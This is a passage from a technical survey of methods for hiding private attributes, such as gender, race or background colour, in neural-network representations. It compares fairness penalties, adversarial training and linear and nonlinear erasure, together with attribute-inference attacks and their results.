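| Woman's positive, woman's negative | Disentangling | 0.87 | 0 |
| Man's positive, man's negative | Disentangling | 0.87 | 0 |
| Woman's positive, man's positive | Entangling | 0.50 | 1 |
| Woman's negative, man's negative | Entangling | 0.50 | 1 |
| Woman's positive, man's negative | Neither | 0 | 0 |
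| Woman's negative, man's positive | Neither | 0.87 | 0 |

At the minimum, for example, both positive reviews can lie at 0° and both negative ones at 90°. Sentiment is now easy to read from the vectors, but gender can't be read from them. $R_\perp$ has fallen from 0.93 to 0.50 and $R_\parallel$ from 0.50 to 0. $R_\perp$ can't go any lower here because it includes each vector's similarity to itself.

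The task label protects accuracy because EnD pulls together only pairs that share it. Declustering with its sign corrected also pulls a woman's positive review towards a man's negative one, which would make their sentiment harder to tell apart.

With more than four reviews, the two terms conflict. If a batch contains two positive reviews by women, the disentangling term pushes them apart even though they share the same sentiment and writer's gender, while the entangling term pulls both towards the men's positive reviews. Their final positions depend on $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

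*Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* (Barbano, Tartaglione and Grangetto, 2022) gives a simpler version without the absolute values. The expected value of each term is then a product of average vectors, so this version shares declustering's weakness of responding only to differences in averages.

### What each term contributes

Tartaglione and colleagues tested EnD on Biased-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. Each digit has its own colour, which appears behind it in most training images, for example 99.7% of them. When a network is trained without EnD, its vectors for these images visibly cluster by colour instead of by digit, a clear case of implicit clustering. The test images have random colours, so a network that relies on colour gets most of them wrong.

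The undefended network recognised 33.4% of the test digits. Accuracy rose to 45.7% with the disentangling term alone, 75.4% with the entangling term alone and 83.7% with both. The entangling term, which uses the task label, accounted for most of the gain, but it needs pairs of images with the same digit and different colours. With batches of 256 images, almost half of the batches would contain no unusually coloured image, and so no such pair.

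### Attacks on networks trained this way

A network that classifies digits without using colour may still encode it. Barbano, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2021) tested for this in *Bridging the gap between debiasing and privacy for deep learning* by training a classifier to predict the colour from the last vector before the output. RUBi, a debiasing method that changes how much each example counts in the loss, improved digit recognition, but colour was easier to predict from its vectors than from the undefended network's. EnD did best of the four methods compared.

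They then attacked EnD on photographs of faces and on chest X-rays, with gender as the private attribute. In *Disentangling private classes through regularization*, Tartaglione, Gennari and Grangetto (2022) ran similar attacks on a related penalty, DisP. DisP pushes the representations of two examples towards a right angle only if the examples have the same attribute and different task labels, so it has no effect on a pair of positive reviews by women. Their attacker was a neural network with two hidden layers. All figures are percentages.

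| Method and task | Attacker, undefended | Attacker, with penalty | Task accuracy, undefended | Task accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnD, hair colour | 59.2 | 50.0 | 70.3 | 91.2 |
| EnD, makeup | 80.6 | 63.9 | 62.0 | 75.9 |
| EnD, age, first training set | 82.4 | 50.0 | 77.2 | 80.2 |
| EnD, age, second training set | 63.7 | 50.1 | 62.0 | 78.8 |
| EnD, pneumonia | 87.1 | 55.3 | 78.1 | 78.0 |
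| DisP, blond hair | 84.8 | 55.8 | 95.7 | 95.3 |
| DisP, makeup | 94.6 | 93.0 | 90.3 | 89.8 |
| DisP, pneumonia | 81.9 | 57.8 | 78.1 | 78.0 |

These gains look much larger than those from declustering on reviews, but several are doubtful. The attacker's accuracies against EnD in the two age experiments are 49.95% and 50.05%, which add up to 100%. If both experiments used the same test photos, an attacker that always answered "woman" in one and "man" in the other would get these figures. It might do this because the vectors held nothing it could use, or because its training failed.

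The blond-hair result for DisP depends heavily on how the photos were divided. In the table, the attacker was right about 90.3% of its own training photos but only 55.8% of the test photos, so it had overfitted. When Tartaglione and colleagues repeated the attack with five-fold cross-validation, where each fifth of the data serves once as the test set, DisP lowered accuracy on test photos only from 88.4% to 80.7%. The original division was at fault, because even on an undefended network trained to detect glasses, the attacker scored 51.2% with that division and 85.2% in cross-validation. DisP probably removed about eight points of leakage from the blond-hair network rather than 29.

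Makeup is a harder case because it matches gender in about 82% of the photos. No penalty could push the attacker's accuracy below that figure without also hiding the makeup. The attacker's 93% is well above it, so the vectors also contained information about gender that makeup doesn't account for. The lower figures for EnD may come partly from the test photos, which seem to have been balanced so that makeup alone doesn't predict gender.

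### Choosing which examples to push away

Contrastive learning trains an encoder by comparing similarities. For each example, called the anchor, the loss is low if the anchor is more similar to its positives than to its negatives. In the supervised version, the positives have the same task label and the negatives have a different one. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification*, changed only the choice of negatives. Their loss, FSCL, is

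$$-\sum_i \frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(s_{ip}/\tau)}{\sum_{k \in N(i)} \exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}$$

where $P(i)$ holds the examples with the anchor's task label, and $N(i)$ holds those with a different label and the *same* private attribute. The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar negatives.

To see why this discourages the encoder from recording gender, suppose that two reviews gain $c$ in similarity if they agree in sentiment and $g$ if their writers have the same gender. The loss rewards a large gap between a positive and a negative:

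- If the positive has the anchor's gender, the gap is $(c + g) - g = c$, so recording gender gains nothing.
- If the positive has the other gender, the gap is $c - g$, so recording gender makes the loss worse.

Ordinary supervised contrastive learning also uses negatives of the other gender. When the positive shares the anchor's gender and the negative does not, the gap is $c + g$, so recording gender lowers the loss. Most comparisons are of this kind when gender and sentiment usually go together. Park and colleagues prove that in an idealised data set of this kind, the ordinary loss falls as the encoder learns more about the attribute.

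A second version, FSCL+, gives every combination of label and attribute equal weight in the loss. Without this, the larger groups dominate the loss and form tighter clusters than the smaller ones.

Park and colleagues measured fairness by *equalised odds*, the average gap between groups in how often the classifier gives each answer to people with the same true label. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, they trained classifiers to predict whether annotators had called a face attractive, with gender as the private attribute. The gap was 30.5 points with ordinary supervised contrastive learning, 11.5 with FSCL and 6.5 with FSCL+. Accuracy fell from 80.5% to 79.1%. FSCL†, a version that trains the encoder without task labels, reduced the gap from 29.4 to 14.8 points.

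Equalised odds measures a classifier's predictions, so it can miss private information that the vectors contain but the classifier ignores. Suppose a developer appends one number to every vector, 1 for women and 0 for men, and the classifier gives it zero weight. Accuracy and equalised odds don't change, but an attacker can read gender perfectly. Park and colleagues' only evidence about the vectors themselves is a pair of t-SNE plots, in which men and women separate with the ordinary loss and mix with FSCL+. As with chest X-rays, mixing in a plot is weak evidence of privacy.

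### Equal averages, unequal spread

*Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Barbano, Dufumier and colleagues, 2022) considers the distances between an anchor and other examples with the same task label. If the encoder ignores gender, a woman's positive review should be as far from men's positive reviews as from other women's. The paper shows that EnD resembles a condition that makes only the average distances equal. In its illustration, examples that share the anchor's attribute are all at distance 2. The others range from 1 to 3 with the same average, but any example at distance 1 or 3 must have the other attribute.

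Their penalty, FairKL, also compares the spread. It treats both sets of distances as normally distributed and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

$$\frac12\left[\frac{\sigma_s^2 + (\mu_s - \mu_d)^2}{\sigma_d^2} - \log\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_d^2} - 1\right]$$

Here $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the anchor's distances to examples that share its attribute, and $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of its distances to examples that don't. If the means are equal and the standard deviations are 0.5 and 1, the penalty is 0.32, whereas a penalty on the means alone would be zero.

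On Biased-MNIST with 99.9% of training digits in their usual colour, FairKL reached 90.5% accuracy on randomly coloured digits, compared with 59.5% for EnD and 11.8% for an undefended network. Part of that gain came from a new contrastive loss used alongside FairKL. With the usual cross-entropy loss, FairKL reached 79.9%, which is the fairer comparison with EnD. When 99% of the training digits have their usual colour, FairKL with the new loss leads EnD by only about three points, 97.9% to 94.8%. All these accuracies are for recognising digits, and no attacker tried to read the colour.

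FairKL can also miss differences between groups. It uses squared distances between vectors of length 1, so the means and variances of those distances depend only on each group's average and covariance. Two groups with the same average and covariance can still be easy to tell apart.

### Two groups at EnD's minimum

In *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning*, Nicollier, Pic and colleagues (2026) treat each of these penalties as an attempt to give every group the same distribution of vectors, and ask how much of that distribution each penalty controls.

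They analyse EnD's disentangling term on its own. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two random vectors from the same group, each with length 1 and $d$ entries, and let $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,|x^\top x'| \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\,(x^\top x')^2 \;=\; \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2) \;=\; \frac1d + \left\lVert \Sigma - \frac1d I \right\rVert_F^2$$

The inequality holds because a number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square. The next step uses the independence of $x$ and $x'$, and the last uses the fact that the diagonal of $\Sigma$ sums to 1. The lowest possible value is therefore $1/d$. A group that reaches it has $\Sigma = I/d$, so its vectors extend equally far, on average, in every direction.

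That does not constrain the rest of the distribution. A group reaches the minimum if its vectors are split evenly among $d$ perpendicular directions, and another group can do the same with different directions. In two dimensions, half the women's vectors could be at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1), while the men's are split evenly between (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Two random women then have a similarity of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.5, the minimum for $d = 2$. The same holds for the men. A nearest-neighbour attacker could still identify everyone's gender correctly.

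If each group also has equally many vectors pointing in the opposite directions, the groups have the same average and covariance as well. Neither declustering nor FairKL would then detect any difference between them.

The disentangling term penalizes such clusters less than an even spread. Vectors spread evenly around a circle have an average absolute similarity of about 0.64, compared with 0.5 for the clusters. In 64 dimensions, the average is about 0.10 for an even spread and 0.016 for the clusters. The entangling term works against this by pulling women's and men's vectors together within each class, but it needs task labels, and the analysis leaves it out.

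FSCL† controls much more of the distribution. The part of its loss that pushes vectors apart is, for each group,

$$\mathbb{E}_x \log \mathbb{E}_{x'} \exp(x^\top x'/\tau)$$

The inner average is high when many of the group's vectors lie near $x$, so it estimates how densely the group fills that part of the space. Averaging its logarithm estimates how far the group is from an even spread over the unit sphere. Nicollier and colleagues show that FSCL† is a special case of their own method, with specific choices of weights and of how to measure the difference. They describe the original FSCL, which also uses task labels, as a restricted form of the same idea.

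### Matching every group to one target

The *Unbiased Open World* (UOW) method builds on self-supervised learning, which needs no task labels. The encoder learns to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same image. It could do this by giving every image the same vector, so recent methods also make the overall distribution of vectors match a fixed target, such as an even spread over a sphere. The vectors can match this target and still reveal private attributes, for example if women's vectors fill one half of the sphere and men's the other.

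UOW makes each group match the target separately. Its loss is

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{copies}} + \lambda\left((1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} D(X_b, Y) + \alpha\, D(X, Y)\right)$$

where $L_{\text{copies}}$ measures the differences between vectors of the same image, $X_b$ stands for the vectors of group $b$, $X$ for all the vectors and $Y$ for the target. $D$ measures how far a distribution is from the target, for instance by MMD.

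With MMD and an even spread as the target, $D(X_b, Y)$ is the average kernel similarity of pairs within the group, minus a constant and rescaled. UOW therefore penalises pairs that share an attribute and lie in the same region, which is how Coavoux and colleagues described declustering. The fixed target keeps the groups aligned, so UOW needs no pairs from different groups. Each group has equal weight, so the encoder can't lower the loss by spreading out the larger group.

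To prove that this hides the attribute, suppose every group's distribution exactly equals the target, and take any region $A$ of the space.

1. The probability that a vector falls in $A$ is the same for every group: $P(X \in A \mid b) = P(Y \in A)$.
2. Averaging over the groups gives $P(X \in A) = P(Y \in A)$.
3. Therefore $P(X \in A, b) = P(X \in A)\,P(b)$ for every region and every group, which is the definition of independence.

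If both groups' vectors match the same fixed target distribution, a region that holds 3% of the women's vectors also holds 3% of the men's. An attacker therefore learns nothing about gender from finding a vector there, whatever classifier they use. The distribution loss for recommender systems matches the groups to each other instead of to a fixed target, but it would give the same guarantee if it reached its exact minimum.

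Making vectors fully independent of gender hides more than EnD's entangling term does, but it can force a classifier to make errors. In the earlier example, where 60% of women's reviews and 40% of men's are positive, a classifier given only vectors independent of gender must call the same share of each group's reviews positive. With equally many women and men, it will be wrong at least 10% of the time. EnD's entangling term pushes women's and men's vectors to be alike only within each class, so the vectors can still record sentiment perfectly, but an attacker can then use sentiment to guess gender with 60% accuracy.

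### From 100% to 74%

Nicollier and colleagues tested UOW on Colored MNIST, where each digit has one of two background colours, and used a five-nearest-neighbour attack to try to recover the colour. When only the overall distribution matched the target, the attack was 100.0% accurate. With UOW, its accuracy fell to 74.0% ± 2.0 points when the target was a uniform distribution over the sphere, and to 70.2% when it was a normal distribution. Digit recognition accuracy rose from 95.8% to 96.0% for the sphere and from 94.7% to 95.6% for the normal distribution.

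Guessing between two equally common colours gives 50% accuracy, so on the sphere the attacker kept about half of its advantage over guessing. The actual leakage could be larger, because a nearest-neighbour attack can miss information that other classifiers detect, as it did for race in chest X-rays. Nicollier and colleagues report no other attack on colour.

One reason for the gap between 74% and the theorem's 50% is that training doesn't reach the minimum. The loss uses $\lambda = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, so matching the two colour groups has a weight of 0.025 and agreement between copies has a weight of 0.95.

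The theorem is also about whole distributions, while each training step uses a batch of 256 images, about 128 of each colour. The penalty acts on vectors with 64 entries and length 1, so if they are evenly spread, each entry has a standard deviation of about 0.125. Even if the two colours had identical distributions, the distance between their averages in one batch would typically be about 0.125. A real difference of that size along one direction would let an attacker guess the colour correctly about 69% of the time, yet it would be hard to detect in a single batch. As with declustering, the noise averages out only over many batches.

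Smaller groups make this much worse. In another experiment, the images showed engraved codes with tiny surface marks. The code was the attribute to hide, and the encoder had to find images with the same marks among images with the same code. Each code appeared with only two sets of marks in a batch. When the loss matched only the separate groups, the retrieval score was 7.5%. When it also matched the overall distribution, with a quarter of the weight, the score rose to 90.7%. Both figures come from single training runs. A group with only one member in a batch drops out of the group term.

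The third reason is where UOW applies its penalty, not the sample size. UOW penalises the output of a small extra network, which developers discard after training, but the attacker reads the encoder's output, one step earlier. The extra network can satisfy the penalty by removing the colour from its own output, while the colour remains in the encoder's vectors.

Nicollier and colleagues trained an encoder on CelebA from scratch. The gap in equalised odds between men and women grew from 3.2 points after 49 passes over the data to 31.7 points after 200, while accuracy rose from 72.0% to 75.8%. They suggest that the discarded network may explain the wider gap. A developer who wants privacy should apply the penalty to the vector that leaves the device.

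### Fairness on faces and birds

For photographs, Nicollier and colleagues measured only accuracy and equalised odds, using CelebA and Waterbirds. Waterbirds shows land and water birds on land or water backgrounds, and the background is the attribute to hide. "Global" matches only the overall distribution. "EnD without labels" is their version of EnD without the entangling term. Each cell gives the equalised-odds gap, then accuracy, both in per cent.

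| Method | CelebA, attractive | CelebA, big nose | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 31.4 / 80.1 | 27.0 / 82.2 | 52.6 / 73.4 |
| FSCL† | 20.4 / 80.4 | 19.1 / 82.3 | 47.2 / 74.2 |
| EnD without labels | 6.0 / 63.8 | 0.1 / 78.8 | 26.2 / 71.1 |
| UOW, sphere | 6.5 / 75.7 | 3.6 / 81.5 | 8.1 / 78.3 |

UOW reduced the gap by more than two thirds on every task. It lowered accuracy by 4.4 points for attractiveness and by less than one point for big noses, and raised it on Waterbirds. FSCL† reduced the gap far less, although in theory it is a version of UOW, so the choice of weights and kernel evidently matters a lot.

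Without its entangling term, EnD lost 16 points of accuracy on attractiveness, which suggests that using the task label had been preventing a large drop. Its almost perfect fairness on big noses probably comes from a classifier that gives everyone the same answer, since its accuracy was 78.8% in every run. Such a classifier has a fairness gap of exactly zero even if an attacker can read gender from every vector.

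UOW can also treat a combination of attributes as one, which addresses the earlier example where age and gender are hidden separately but not together. For attractiveness on CelebA, Nicollier and colleagues matched the four combinations of gender and age group to the target. This reduced the gap across the four groups from 29.0 to 12.8 points, compared with 22.9 when they matched gender and age separately. But matching gender alone reduced it to 13.0. Testing whether joint matching hides more would require attacking the vectors with a classifier that is given each person's age group and tries to predict their gender.

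## How do adversarial training and erasure compare, and what limits every method?

Adversarial training can remove more than half of an attacker's advantage with almost no loss in task performance, but it can also ruin task performance and still leave the attribute readable. Erasure edits the vectors after training. Its linear form is proven to work against linear attackers but barely hinders a small neural network, while a recent nonlinear form brought ten attackers close to chance. When the attribute is correlated with the task label, no representation can completely hide the attribute and still perfectly record the label.

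### The adversarial objective

On reviews and news articles, Coavoux and colleagues found adversarial classification steadier than declustering. Song and Shmatikov give the objective for this kind of training, which in the notation used so far is

$$\min_{r,\,C}\;\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma \log D(z \mid r(x)) - \log C(y \mid r(x))\bigr]$$

Here $C$ is the task classifier and $D$ is the simulated attacker. Each assigns a probability to the correct answer based on the representation $r(x)$. Training alternates between updating $D$ to raise the probability it gives the true attribute $z$, and updating the encoder and $C$ to raise the probability of the task label $y$ while lowering the probability $D$ gives $z$. The constant $\gamma$ sets the weight on hiding the attribute.

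If $C$ and $D$ were always the best possible classifiers, the objective would equal $H(y \mid r) - \gamma H(z \mid r)$, where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the vector $r$. Uncertainty about the attribute is highest when the vector contains no information about it, so in this ideal case training would protect the attribute from every attacker.

In practice $D$ is a small network that always lags behind the encoder's changes. Suppose it has learned that women's vectors lie on the left and men's on the right. The encoder can make $D$ wrong about everyone by swapping the sides, but a new attacker trained on the swapped vectors would still classify everyone correctly. This may be part of why Elazar and Goldberg's simulated attacker ended up at chance while a new one with the same architecture did not.

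### Tests on seven networks

Song and Shmatikov applied adversarial training, with $\gamma = 1$, to the seven networks they had attacked without a defence. They also tested a penalty based on mutual information $I$, which trains the encoder to maximise

$$I(r; y) - \beta\, I(r; x) - \lambda\, I(r; z)$$

The $\beta$ term makes the encoder discard information about the input in general, and the $\lambda$ term does the same for the attribute. Training uses a bound on these quantities that involves reconstructing the input from the vector and the attribute together. The new attacker had the same architecture as the simulated one. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

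| Data (task / attribute) | Task: undefended | Adversarial | Information | Attacker: baseline | Undefended | Adversarial | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health (mortality / age) | 84.3 | 80.2 | 82.6 | 16.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 26.6 |
| UTKFace (gender / race) | 90.4 | 90.2 | 88.2 | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| FaceScrub (gender / identity) | 98.8 | 97.9 | 97.7 | 1.4 | 33.7 | 30.2 | 10.6 |
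| Places365 (indoors / scene) | 91.4 | 90.8 | 89.8 | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 2.3 |
| Twitter (age / author) | 76.2 | 58.0 | – | 6.9 | 38.5 | 34.3 | – |
| Yelp (score / author) | 57.8 | 56.8 | – | 15.9 | 33.1 | 27.3 | – |
| Heads (identity / same photo) | 77.3 | 52.0 | 29.6 | 68.5 | 88.0 | 70.0 | 82.0 |

On UTKFace, adversarial training removed nearly half of the attacker's advantage over the baseline, and the gender classifier lost only 0.2 points. The trade-off was worse on Twitter. The age classifier lost 18 points, about three fifths of its advantage over always guessing the most common age, and the attacker still identified the author of 34% of tweets.

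Some of the loss on Twitter may have been unavoidable. If each author belongs to one age group, a vector that hides the author completely must hide the age too. The same applies to FaceScrub and Places365. A fairer target in these cases is the accuracy an attacker could reach from the task label alone, which is at most 2.74% for Places365. On that dataset, the information penalty reduced the attacker's accuracy to 2.29% and lowered task accuracy by 1.6 points, the best result in the table. The same penalty was the worst choice for the photos of heads, where face recognition collapsed and the attacker still did well.

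Raising $\gamma$ to strengthen the defence didn't help much. On FaceScrub and Twitter, it lowered task accuracy further and changed the attacker's accuracy little. On UTKFace and Yelp, it made the attacker more accurate. Song and Shmatikov suggest that the simulated attacker may have come to dominate training.

### Undoing the protection

A protected vector may still contain the attribute in a form that an ordinary attacker has trouble finding. Song and Shmatikov therefore built a "de-censoring" attack for someone who can run the protected encoder on labelled inputs:

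1. Train a separate, unprotected network on those inputs to predict the private attribute.
2. Run each input through both networks, which gives a protected and an unprotected vector.
3. Train a one-layer network $T$ to turn the protected vector into the unprotected one, by minimising the squared distance between them.
4. Train a classifier to predict the attribute from the output of $T$, then apply both to an intercepted vector.

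$T$ receives only the protected vector, so it can't add information about the person. The second network helps by providing an example of an easily readable vector.

This raised inference against adversarial training from 30.2% to 40.4% for identity on FaceScrub, from 53.3% to 59.4% for race on UTKFace, and from 12.6% to 19.7% for scene on Places365. The gains were 2 to 4 points on tweets and Yelp reviews, and there was almost no gain on health records.

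The FaceScrub result is higher than the 33.7% that the simpler attacker reached on the undefended network. De-censoring must therefore be a stronger attack in general, and some of the gain does not come from undoing the defence. Running it on the undefended networks would separate the two effects, but Song and Shmatikov report no such test. Against the information penalty, de-censoring gained 5.8 points on FaceScrub and at most about one point elsewhere, probably because the $\beta$ term had removed information about the input instead of disguising it.

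### Layers left unprotected

Most defences protect only the vector that leaves the device, so someone who has the network itself can re-train it from an earlier layer. On FaceScrub, Song and Shmatikov protected one of five layers at a time, then re-trained the network to recognise identities and compared it with a new network trained on the same data.

With $\gamma = 0.75$ on the last layer, re-training from the layer before it still beat the new network by 7.2 points. Protecting the first layer instead, at $\gamma = 0.5$, removed nearly all of this benefit wherever the attacker started, and lowered gender accuracy by only 1.7 points. But raising $\gamma$ to 1 on the first layer lowered gender accuracy by 45 points, to exactly the level of always guessing the more common gender.

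This attack matters less for the hotel review, because an eavesdropper who has only the final vector can't run the earlier layers on it. It matters when a company publishes its network, or when a phone sends the output of an early layer to save computation.

### Linear erasure

Erasure leaves the encoder unchanged and applies a fixed function to its output. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that a linear classifier can learn nothing about an attribute if and only if every group has the same average vector.

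The proof that equal averages prevent linear prediction of gender is short. A linear classifier's average score for women depends only on the women's average vector, and likewise for men. The usual training losses are convex, so the average loss over a group is never lower than the loss at the group's average score. If women and men have the same average vector, they also have the same average score, and giving everyone that score yields an expected loss no higher than the classifier's. Conversely, if the averages differ, adjusting each person's score slightly according to their vector's position along the difference lowers the loss.

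Equal averages are also what the corrected declustering penalty aims for when the groups are equal in size. LEACE gets there in one step. For a binary attribute, its formula reduces to

$$r' = r - \frac{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} (r - \mu)}{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta}\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the group mean difference, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the average and covariance of all the vectors. Every vector moves along $\Delta$, by an amount that brings the two averages together. Of all the linear maps (with a constant shift) that do this, LEACE changes the vectors least, in mean squared distance.

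In the earlier example with 128 coordinates, LEACE removes the leak by setting the first coordinate to the same value for everyone. In the example with women at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and men at (0, 1) and (1, 0), the averages already agree, so LEACE changes nothing and a nearest-neighbour attacker is still always right. The straight line also still gets 75% right, which the theorem allows because it limits a linear classifier's expected loss, not its accuracy.

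Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies, each labelled with a profession and a gender. After erasure, logistic regression on vectors from BERT, a language model, could predict gender no better than guessing. Accuracy in predicting professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

LEACE protects much better against linear attackers than against nonlinear ones. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, applied it to four image encoders and 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA. In each pair, one attribute was the task label and the other was the secret. On new faces, linear attackers reached an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing, because LEACE makes the groups' average representations match exactly only on the data used to compute its formula. Small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

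### Nonlinear erasure

To stop a nonlinear attacker, the whole distribution of vectors has to match across groups. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) look for an orthogonal projection that makes the groups' densities match. Such a projection deletes some directions and keeps the rest. In the four-cluster example, deleting the second coordinate is enough, because women and men are then both at 0 half the time and at 1 the other half. But no projection can hide a difference in spread that exists in every direction unless it deletes everything. In the earlier example of normally distributed groups with unequal spreads, dividing each vector by its length would hide the difference, but that is not a linear operation.

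Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, train a small network to transform the vectors. Their measure of leakage is the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC):

$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} \tilde{k}(r_i, r_j)\,\tilde{l}(z_i, z_j)$$

Here $k$ measures how similar two vectors are, $l$ measures how similar two people's attributes are, and the tilde marks the same centring as in distance covariance. So this is a pairwise penalty with centred factors. For a binary attribute with shares $p$ and $1-p$, the penalty equals $2p^2(1-p)^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2$ if $l$ is 1 when two people have the same attribute value and 0 otherwise.

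Obliviator works in rounds, each with two steps:

1. Train the network to lower the HSIC between its output and the private attribute, while raising the HSIC between its output and the task label, the original vectors and the vectors from the previous round.
2. Find functions of the output that have no covariance with the attribute and as much as possible with the information worth keeping. Their values become the vectors for the next round.

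The rounds continue until attackers perform close to the majority baseline. When task labels are unavailable, the method uses the original vectors to determine what to keep.

Akbari and colleagues' evaluation is stricter than most. They train ten attackers, three runs of a neural network with two hidden layers and a kernel classifier with seven settings, and report the best result. In one test, after a single round of training with a larger network, the neural attackers were at chance, but a kernel classifier was right about 80% of the time. When they reduced the number of dimensions, the neural attackers did as well as the kernel classifier, so the information had been there all along and the neural attackers had not learned to use it.

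By this standard, the best earlier method still left attackers 12 to 14 points above the baseline on three text collections, with a BERT model fine-tuned for the task and erasure that used task labels. Obliviator brought attackers close to the baseline on all three and kept more task accuracy at every level of leakage. Removing the last few points of leakage takes most of the computing time. For the fine-tuned biography vectors, erasure took about 98 minutes on one graphics card, and 93 of those were spent reducing accuracy at predicting gender from 63% to chance, about 54%.

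Belrose and colleagues conjecture that it is intractable in general to hide an attribute from every possible attacker without destroying the other information in a vector, because the vector could contain the attribute in encrypted form. Obliviator, by Akbari and colleagues, doesn't refute this, since real encoders don't encrypt anything and the method was tested against only ten attackers. An HSIC of zero proves independence only with a suitable kernel, and Obliviator approximates its kernel with a few thousand random features, so the evidence for privacy is still that those attackers failed to recover the attribute.

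### When the attribute predicts the label

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable however good the method is. He and colleagues use 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task is to detect a collapsed lung. The secret is whether the patient has a chest tube, which would reveal past treatment. Their counts give these probabilities:

| | Chest tube | No tube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 6.5% | 10.1% | 16.6% |
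| No collapsed lung | 0.9% | 82.5% | 83.4% |
| Total | 7.4% | 92.6% | 100% |

Among X-rays with a tube, 88% show a collapsed lung. Among the others, 11% do. Now suppose a representation contains no information at all about tubes. A classifier that uses it must report a collapsed lung for the same share $q$ of both groups, so its error rate is at least

$$0.074\,\lvert 0.88 - q \rvert + 0.926\,\lvert 0.11 - q \rvert$$

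This is smallest at $q = 0.11$, where it is about 5.7%. In general, if the groups have shares $p$ and $1-p$ and label rates $a$ and $b$, the error is at least $\min(p, 1-p)\,\lvert a - b \rvert$. For equal groups with rates of 60% and 40%, this bound is 10%, as in the earlier example with reviews.

In this case, the 5.7% error rate comes entirely from errors on patients with tubes. The classifier could report a collapsed lung in only 11% of their X-rays, so it would miss at least 1,098 of the 1,253 that show one.

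Akbari and colleagues measured how the loss of sentiment accuracy grows as sentiment becomes more correlated with race, using a tweet's dialect (African-American or Standard American English) as a stand-in for its author's race. They varied the shares of happy and sad tweets written in African-American English, keeping the sum of the two shares at 100 per cent, and ran Obliviator without sentiment labels. The table gives sentiment accuracy in per cent.

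| Happy tweets in African-American English | Undefended | Attacker cut to 65% | Attacker cut to 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4 | 74.8 | 74.5 |
| 60% | 75.6 | 72.9 | 69.6 |
| 70% | 74.2 | 68.8 | 62.8 |
| 80% | 72.4 | 64.1 | 57.8 |

Hiding race lowers the sentiment score by less than a point when race and sentiment are unrelated, and by almost 15 points when their correlation is strongest. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the skewed sample, which they say gives a biased estimate of the dependence. The calculation for X-rays suggests a simpler reason, which is that race and sentiment really are related in the skewed tweets, so a method that removes one has to remove part of the other. A developer who can collect a balanced sample should fit the eraser on it.

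### Hiding only what the label doesn't reveal

A hospital that shares vectors for diagnosing collapsed lungs has already agreed to reveal the diagnosis, and the diagnosis alone predicts who has a tube with an AUC of 0.886. A more reasonable aim is to reveal nothing more about the tube than the diagnosis does, so that among patients with the same diagnosis, the vectors don't show who has one.

He and colleagues prove that this aim conflicts with LEACE's. Suppose that, within each diagnosis, a linear score has the same average for patients with and without tubes: $g_1$ for a collapsed lung and $g_0$ otherwise. Across all patients, the average is then $g_0 + 0.88(g_1 - g_0)$ with a tube and $g_0 + 0.11(g_1 - g_0)$ without one. LEACE makes these two averages equal, which requires $g_1 = g_0$, so the average score doesn't distinguish the diagnoses either.

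The experiment supports this. After LEACE was applied to vectors from the radiology encoder RAD-DINO, a linear classifier's AUC for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731, but a neural network's fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. An attacker who saw only the vectors could predict the tube with an AUC of 0.804. This was lower than the 0.886 from using the diagnosis, so a hospital might conclude that the vectors were safe to release. But an attacker who also knew the diagnosis still reached 0.771 among patients who shared it.

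The paper's variant of LEACE instead equalises the averages within each diagnosis, which restored the linear classifier to 0.865 and left the attacker at 0.767. The benefit depends on a strong correlation. Across 85 CelebA pairs, most of them weakly related, the average task improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Neither the original LEACE nor this variant stops a nonlinear attacker.

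One published defence takes each patient's vector and subtracts whatever a linear regression predicts from the patient's recorded attribute. Among patients with the same diagnosis, this made the attribute easier to predict, raising a neural attacker's AUC by 0.07 to 0.14 compared with the original vectors. Patients with tubes all get the same shift and the others don't, so the defence can add information about the attribute to the vectors, much as the user-to-user loss may have done with gender.

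### The limits of least privilege

A developer might hope for a representation that reveals the task label and nothing else about *any* attribute. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, prove that this is usually impossible. They require that for every attribute $S$ of the input,

$$\log_2 \frac{\Pr[\text{attacker guesses } S \text{ from } r \text{ and } y]}{\Pr[\text{attacker guesses } S \text{ from } y \text{ alone}]} \le \gamma$$

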